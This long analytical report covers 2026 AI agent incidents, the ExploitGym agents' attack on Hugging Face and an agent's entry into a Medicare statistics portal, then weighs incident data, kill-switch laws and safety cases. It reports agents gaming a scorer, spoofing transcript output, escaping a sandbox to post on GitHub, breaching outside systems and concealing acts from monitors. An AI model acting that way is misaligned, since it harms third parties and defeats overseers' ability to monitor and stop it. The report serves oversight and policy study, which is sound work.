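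OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work inside OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

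Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and some looked to Hugging Face for information about how the scorer worked. They expected it to check their methods as well as their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check methods, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

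Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It announced the break-in on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

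OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the agents got in. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the attack was already fading. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once.

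Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack, because nobody there knew about it. Hugging Face knew but had no way to switch the agents off, so it could only shut them out. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems and continued until 19 July. An off switch is of little use if the people who can see the harm and the people who control the switch work for different companies.

OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version, which was in light use.

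An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, also took part. Both ran without the instructions and review systems that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the harness and instructions from Codex, its coding product, could cut attempts to compromise systems outside the task by more than 99%. That is encouraging, although OpenAI designed and ran the experiments itself after the attack.

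### What the agents had written down

The agents' records had contained the evidence all along. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces written reasoning in which an agent noted that it was attacking another company with a leaked access token. It called this "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another agent paused because it was not supposed to harm real systems, but a third then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

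No person could have kept up with the board, which received about nine messages or files a minute. Reading 70,000 of them at one a minute would take a full-time reader more than six months. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to search the records, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable.

Software could have read the records at the time. OpenAI has since begun monitoring written reasoning, and it reports that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this attack, and it gives no false alarm rate. An alert might also have led to the same decision as on 27 June.

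The records were not entirely accurate either. Some agents made the transcript show one command while a different one ran, so that they would appear to have solved their tasks properly. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. The two claims are hard to reconcile fully, and Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs. Both groups agree that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed little or no interest in fooling people.

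The false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the transcripts showed the agents setting them up. A careful reader could therefore have learned that later entries might be false. But the investigators can't rule out having missed larger deceptions, since a better forgery would be harder to find.

### A post that should have stayed private

OpenAI had already dealt with a persistent agent elsewhere in the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which staff were using on a limited basis. Staff asked the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack. The contest's rules called for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of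 its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and an off switch could not have kept them from using the model's method. Six later record-breaking entries cite that method.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, not just each step. If the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

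To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no harm only because it timed out, so "low severity" seems too lenient a rating. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the recreated situations, which makes the test less exact.

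OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access to the model, so the monitor was presumably in use while the ExploitGym agents were attacking Hugging Face. It might have caught the attack, but OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on staff using models for coding and covered research and testing much less.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

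OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning and actions of every model connected to tools, including during training and testing. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to verify the alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish in that time that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

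The most important change is probably the rule about uncertainty, which requires staff to pause a run unless they can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. But they had correctly identified what the agents were doing, so the rule would have helped only if they had counted unauthorised messages between agents as a real problem.

OpenAI is also developing tools to stop all runs of a particular test, agent or type of work across the company. Such tools would have been useful in late July, when it took ten days to find and shut down every version of the models involved.

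OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the urgency of these improvements partly to Astra's abilities. The July agents wrote down nearly everything they were doing, but Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so a monitor that would have caught those agents might miss a similar attack by Astra.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, Australia. It was supposed to use public statistics. When it couldn't get the data it needed, it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed public and non-public files. It did not access individual patients' records.

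OpenAI found the access later, while reviewing its models' past activity. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI dated the discovery to mid-August, although the article elsewhere gives July. OpenAI did not email the agency that runs the service until 10 September. It is unclear what ended the agent's access, and the agent may have finished its task without anyone stopping it.

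Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing those affected, but should have told them much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

The log allowed OpenAI to discover an intrusion that the victim had missed, but at least six weeks too late to prevent harm.

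### How long it took to notice

| Case | When the agents acted | Who noticed first | Time until someone noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access at OpenAI | From 12 May | An OpenAI team | About two weeks | The rebuild of 5 and 6 July, but only until 8 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Less than three days | Hugging Face cut off access, after many runs had already ended |
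| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | 13 to 19 July | OpenAI's security tool | About six days | OpenAI stopped the test runs |
| Post on GitHub | By early July | Unclear | Unclear, but OpenAI closed the post quickly | OpenAI closed the post and later paused access to the model |
| Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, reviewing past activity | Between 6 and 11 weeks | Unclear |

The attack on OpenAI's own systems went unnoticed for about 147 hours, and the first runs began to stop less than six hours after it was noticed. Noticing the attack therefore took about 96% of the total time, a similar pattern to the earlier example of the deleted customer records.

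Security systems, not people reading the agents' logs, raised the first alarms in the two July attacks. AISI's security team noticed its own incident that month through unusual data transfers. These alarms don't depend on an agent being honest about what it is doing, but they tend to come late because the agent must first do something unusual on the network.

Information Age reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have hacked other organisations' websites, although Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government sites.

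### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

A handful of cases from one company can't show how often people stop harmful AI systems. Perez looked for a broader answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used the May 2026 version, which predates the attack on Hugging Face, and set aside 80 incidents to develop his method, leaving 1,400.

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed in advance and decided the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

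In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping centre in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. Perez recorded no stop, even though the centre withdrew its robots within days.

Of the 241 incidents in which a system was stopped, only 32 involved a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the rest. This suggests that people usually stop AI systems by means other than an emergency off switch, though most systems in the database were not agents.

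Stops were more common for more autonomous systems:

| Type of system | Incidents | Share with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that act with little or no autonomy | 883 | 18% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 23% |
| Systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% |

The pattern remained when Perez accounted for the type of harm. He doesn't know whether people are more wary of autonomous systems or those systems are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that a self-driving car has an identifiable operator and often a permit that a regulator can suspend, while a fake video may have neither.

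Perez's most autonomous group includes self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software agents, and 81 of its 120 incidents involved physical harm, so we can't conclude from it that Level 5 software agents are easier to stop. He also looked at incidents where a stop would have been possible but nobody had set one up. In the most autonomous group, 30 systems lacked the technology needed to stop them, and only six of those were software agents. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, one of them a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer.

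### How far to trust the classifications

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system. Chance agreement inflates this figure because "no stop" was the right answer in most incidents. Two coders who each gave that answer in a random 80% of cases would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

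The models agreed less on whether a stop had been possible (60%), and they agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it. The finding about autonomy therefore relies on some of the weakest data in the study, although Perez himself settled disagreements about the most autonomous systems.

Both models can also agree and be wrong. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five. The overall result looks more secure than these details suggest, because his rules for disputed cases favoured finding a stop. Settling those cases the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

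### Incidents that nobody publishes

A bigger problem is that the database contains only reported incidents. If an employee stops an agent before it does any damage, there is usually no victim to complain and nothing for a journalist to write about. Perez acknowledges that such successes are less likely to be recorded.

The effect could be large. Suppose people stop 500 of 1,000 harmful systems in time, and the public hears about 50 of those but 200 of the other 500. The record would then contain 250 incidents, and people would have stopped the system in only 50 of them. That is 20%, about the share Perez found, even though people stopped half of the systems in this example.

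The few recent agent incidents with detailed public timelines may be unusual, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. It is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for others, which costs more than $500,000 a day. A company that never searched its logs would have fewer incidents to report and might look safer.

Outside investigators can help, but they need a company's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators state that they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR wants independent investigations after incidents like this one to examine whether training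 caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

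## What does the law require of logs and off switches?

Hugging Face stopped the attack on the company with its own defences, not through any law written for AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding duties about stopping a system in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

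Perez argues that the law has to settle four questions: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. A duty to install a switch mainly addresses the first question. OpenAI's staff already had a way to end the test run on 27 June, but they didn't think the evidence justified using it.

### What the EU AI Act demands

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules on logs and off switches, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which depends on what the system is for. Screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan count as high-risk uses, but ordinary programming doesn't. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which probably covers the AI Scientist. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants can take on the developer's duties as well as its own.

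Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't require a tamper-proof log or a copy of the model's reasoning, so a log could probably comply while omitting much of what a script did.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to monitor it and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum would be too short to investigate a hiring agent whose bias became visible only after years of decisions.

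Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
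- intervene, or interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Could a Level 5 agent satisfy Article 14?

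Suppose a company gives a Level 5 agent 2,000 job applications and asks for a shortlist of 20. The overseer can read the log, end the run and ignore the shortlist. If they also understand the agent well enough to judge its work, this arrangement could plausibly comply with the law, because the shortlist has no effect until a person uses it.

Now suppose the agent also emails the rejections, and the overseer might see that it is about to reject a good candidate because it misread a date. They can't correct that one decision and let the run continue, because their only control is the off switch. They could apologise to the candidate afterwards, which arguably reverses the output, but that doesn't help a candidate who has already accepted another job. Article 14 seems to expect more control over individual decisions than Level 5 allows. The simplest remedy is to hold each rejection until a person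 approves it, which makes the agent Level 4 at that step.

The article containing the words "appropriate and proportionate" also says that oversight must match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a more autonomous agent should need stronger oversight. This weakens the argument that those words leave room for a single switch. The developer could better argue that the overseer doesn't have to be the user. Level 5 limits only the person who made the request, so the company could give a second employee the power to correct the agent. The overseer does have to be human, so the company can't rely on a monitor alone.

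The off switch may also fail to meet the legal requirement. If it stops the agent after 900 of the 1,980 rejections, someone still has to work out which candidates have heard. It is unclear whether that counts as a safe state, and regulators haven't yet had to apply the rule.

Article 14 is more realistic about people than many policies on human oversight because it names automation bias as a problem. But awareness alone may not help much. In Skitka and colleagues' experiments, training people about the bias didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

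### California's two attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering very large AI models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy of the model they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his objection that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI, whatever the risk.

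Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. As Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but sets a high threshold for reporting.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. His order of 18 September told two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order itself didn't require one.

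The agencies' report proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt when a model poses an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of escaping human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what happened. The proposal covers more of Perez's questions than SB 1047 did, and it partly addresses when a system may run again.

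CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use the kill switch when a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and show that they can shut down their models. These measures all need new legislation, which legislators can propose from 7 December.

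### Four bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review, covers three bills on the subject, and Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes a fourth. None had become law by the start of December 2026:

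| Bill | What it would require | Who could order a stop | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers report incidents and undergo independent audits. | The Secretary of Commerce, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November |
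| AI Emergency Button Act | Anyone selling an advanced model in the US builds in a kill switch. | The company that developed the model | Senator Rand Paul blocked fast-track passage on 16 September. |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | A federal agency writes standards for finding, monitoring and controlling agents. | No new government power; organisations could cut off agents on their own networks. | Introduced in the House in September |

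All four bills will expire if they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants a vote before then. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the president will still be a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may act sooner than Congress.

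Of the four, the Stop Rogue AI Act most directly addresses the problems of running an agent. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would issue guidance on how to keep an inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, keep tamper-proof logs of its actions, and revoke its access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to adopt these safeguards, but they would be voluntary for other companies.

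### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others a system whose development used over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing replies, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, and shut the system down.

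The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
3. The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
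4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The first and fourth kinds are very broad. Some models in the ShutdownMod tests postponed a stop. If that counts as interference, a large company could have incidents to report every day, with each report due within 15 days. The fourth kind could cover an agent that merely misunderstood its task. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the bill leaves much to the Secretary's judgement.

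After an order, the company must preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the department then verifies. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking the Secretary doesn't suspend the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that takes in $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, could afford that for a while, though the Attorney General could also sue.

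The bill might not have applied to the attack that inspired it, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* also describes the government's power as covering deployed models, but the model that did most of the damage was for internal use. OpenAI could still face the argument that a test stops being structured once its agents attack another company, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this dispute because its emergency orders could also cover development and internal use.

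The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to be able to stop its system, but it wouldn't necessarily give users an off switch. A customer whose agent has no stop button might still have to ask the company for help.

### The case against a mandatory switch

A shutdown can hurt people it wasn't aimed at, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic about foreign users did. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses that depend on a model. To limit such harm, the Secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures under the bill, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version, and take into account the risk to critical infrastructure. These measures help only if companies build and test them beforehand.

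Paul objected to the scope, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a fair question about an open-ended mandate, but it matters less for the AI Kill Switch Act, whose cost and revenue thresholds exclude most software.

The danger of misuse is harder to dismiss. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. A government could shut down a company it disliked and cite a vague loss of control. One reply is that the government already stops models without such a law. According to Perez, the June order disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic disputed the need for the order but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. A law could at least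 require reasons, a report to Congress and court review. But the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary judge both the incident and the company's first appeal, so California's least-restrictive rule and early access to a court look like better protection.

The AI Emergency Button Act removes that danger by leaving the decision to companies, but that wouldn't have helped on 27 June. Government orders, though, will rarely be quick. OpenAI was slow to stop even its own agents on 19 July, and a Secretary who first had to consult two other officials might well take longer. The government's power is therefore more useful when a company refuses to act than when an agent is quickly doing damage.

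No order can recall copies of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. SB 1047 therefore covered only copies under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act could apply to a large company that hosts such a model for others, but not to someone running it at home. A mandate can still be useful within these limits, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running under OpenAI's control.

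Perez supports a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent, but he would apply it at every point where someone can halt the agent and add emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. He compares the law of stopping AI with older rules for machines, including an 1893 act of Congress that required continuous brakes on interstate trains. Because the people overseeing an agent often can't see why they should stop it, as a train driver usually can, Perez would also give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a stop. He would require fallbacks that don't depend on AI in case the stop fails.

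## What would a safety case have to show?

A safety case for these agents has to show that the logs and off switch would stop a harmful run. A company could obey a law that requires both without showing this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The developer normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. An independent reviewer checks it, and then a board or regulator decides.

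Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers once assured safety by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules didn't encourage developers to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

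### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is the main claim, here that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, for example that the model lacks each of several dangerous abilities. The evidence includes test results and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

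The scope covers the setting in which the argument holds, including who can use the model and what safeguards surround it, and how long the conclusions last. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software people use with the model, after which the developer must write a new safety case.

The main claim has to be about an outcome, for example that the off switch shuts down every part of the agent within a minute. A statement that staff test the switch every month only describes a procedure, though the tests are evidence for the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that safety cases in other industries assess how confident the developer should be in the argument, and that work on the safety case continues throughout a system's life.

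### Five claims for a log and an off switch

Suppose a developer argues that a Level 5 agent is safe enough because an employee can read its log and switch it off. That argument needs five claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts appear in the log. | Staff plant harmful acts, some of them inside scripts and helper agents, and compare the log with records from banks, networks and other outside services. | An outside record of a harmful act that the log omits |
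| Someone notices in time. | The people and monitors who will do the job look for planted faults in realistic logs, at their normal workload. | Faults that they miss or find only after the damage |
| That person presses the switch. | Drills with ambiguous alarms and a real cost to stopping, plus records of how staff handled past alerts | An alert that staff understood but did not act on |
| The switch works. | Repeated stops with helpers and scheduled jobs running, and with an agent that tries to carry on | A helper, job or restarted copy that is still working afterwards |
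| What happened before the stop is tolerable. | Limits on the agent's spending, access and speed, and tests of whether staff can restore what it changed | One possible act that does more damage than the objective allows |

OpenAI has some evidence on whether monitoring can detect an attack in time. It tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test usefully compares the delay with the time available, but OpenAI already knew about this attack when it expanded the monitoring. A harder test would use attacks that the monitors' designers had never seen.

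An incident in September is better evidence because nobody staged it. A model in training reached the live internet through a fault in DNS, which turns website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that such monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

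A written rule, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert, is weak evidence that anyone will press the switch. A reviewer would want to see what staff did after the last 50 alerts, especially when a pause would have delayed important work.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an off switch for any job that uses a model on the company's research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every job has an identification number, and the servers that run the models check with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone ends the job, the servers refuse its requests, so the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests.

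An advantage of this design is that the stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, which an agent might be able to change. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running without the model. OpenAI also hasn't published independent test results or said how often it has used the system. Control Room is therefore decent evidence that the model will stop, but much weaker evidence that everything the agent started will stop too.

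The developer would need about 59 successful drills in a row to support a claim that the switch works at least 95% of the time.

OpenAI's figures also give an idea of how much harm the fifth claim has to cover. Suppose the monitors take 15 minutes to flag an act, a person takes three minutes to open the alert and 30 to check it, and Control Room takes 35 seconds. An agent that acts once a second would take 2,915 actions in that time. The developer would have to show that the combined damage from those actions was tolerable.

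### What the claims add up to

Suppose 99% of harmful episodes appear in the log. Someone notices 80% of those in time, presses the switch in 90% of the cases they notice, and the switch works 95% of the time. The share of harmful episodes that the company stops is then

0.99 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68

Roughly a third of harmful episodes therefore continue, although none of the four figures looks alarming by itself. The figures are invented, and 80% for noticing may be too high, given how often people miss rare events. The claim about tolerable harm isn't part of the multiplication because it concerns how much damage the agent does, not whether it stops.

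A perfect switch would raise the share of harmful episodes stopped to only 71%, while noticing 95% of the logged episodes would raise it to 80%. Stopping 99% of harmful episodes would require each of the four safeguards to fail no more than about once in 400 times.

Whether stopping 68% of harmful episodes is enough depends on how much harm the rest do. If an agent has ten harmful episodes a year and each wastes $200 of computing, the three or so that nobody stops cost about $650. But if an episode could kill 1,000 people, stopping 68% of such episodes only reduces the risk to about a third. To meet the one-in-ten-million target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer would need some other reason to believe that such episodes almost never begin.

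### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the rates is correct only if each one describes the episodes that remain after the earlier steps. The 95% for the switch, for example, has to be its success rate on agents that have already done harm and been caught. A developer is more likely to measure it in drills on well-behaved agents, and an agent that has just bypassed a security control may be much harder to stop.

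Even rates measured on harmful episodes can mislead if the developer averages each one separately. An agent that conceals its acts may also resist shutdown, so the same episodes can defeat several safeguards. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful episodes are simple mistakes and the agent conceals what it is doing in the other 100. These invented figures produce the same four averages as before:

| | 900 mistakes | 100 concealed episodes | All 1,000 |
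|---|---|---|---|
| The act appears in the log | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Someone notices in time | 88% | 8% | 80% |
| That person presses the switch | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| The switch works | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| The company stops the episode | 84% | 2% | 75% |

The company stops 75% of the episodes, more than the 68% calculated by multiplying the averages. The figure is higher because the switch tends to fail in episodes that nobody notices, which the company would have failed to stop anyway. But the company stops hardly any of the concealed episodes, which are probably the most dangerous.

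If an unstopped mistake costs $1,000 and an unstopped concealed episode costs $100,000, a developer using the 68% figure would expect losses of about $3.5 million, but the real losses would be about $10 million. Developers should therefore report separate results for agents that conceal and resist, even if the agents in those tests were instructed to do so.

There is some evidence that these faults occur together. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was reportedly less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. One model can't establish a general pattern, but a safety case that assumed the two faults were unrelated would have been wrong about this model.

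Overlap does more harm when one safeguard is supposed to back up another. If an employee and a monitor each miss 20% of harmful acts independently, both will miss only 4%. But if they both rely on the agent's written reasoning, one misleading passage can fool them both, and the share they both miss could be close to 20%. Testing them on the same episodes would measure that share.

### Other reasons an agent might be safe

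A developer could make the safety case without relying on oversight, by arguing that the agent is unable to do serious harm, that its environment would contain the harm, or that the agent is trustworthy.

An inability argument is a case that the agent couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues expect this to work for models without dangerous abilities, and it works very well for an agent whose only tool is a calculator. For stronger models, the evidence is harder to trust. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) covers systems that hide their true capabilities and objectives, and such a system could deliberately do badly on a hacking test. In a 2024 sketch, Anthropic imagines that developers can no longer rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe, deliberately fail capability tests or undermine monitoring. OpenAI can't plausibly argue that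 its strongest models are unable to hack other companies, since some of them have done it.

In a containment argument, the developer accepts that the agent might do something harmful but claims that the effects can't leave its environment. The evidence comes from serious attempts to escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers isolated from the real one), on a network with no internet connection. The company has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is more convincing than having people inspect the design, because the agents in July found routes that people had missed. Testing with a model weaker than the one in the sandbox would prove little.

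A single escape refutes a claim of complete containment. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face attack that sandboxing alone isn't enough for highly capable models. Containment also doesn't protect against bad results that people take out of the sandbox themselves, such as a false finding in a paper.

The argument from trustworthiness is that the agent could do harm but won't. If it succeeds, it is the most useful of the three, because the agent can have broad access. It is also the hardest to support, since good behaviour in tests may not continue in real use, particularly if the model can tell the difference. OpenAI says it can't yet rely fully on a model's alignment (roughly, its tendency to act as people intend) to prevent harm during research, so it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring then. Alignment becomes more important as models gain wider access in deployment, so the safety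 case relies more on the argument with the weakest evidence when the agent can do more damage.

### Two agents with the same controls

The setting can matter more than the log or the switch. The two agents below are both at Level 5:

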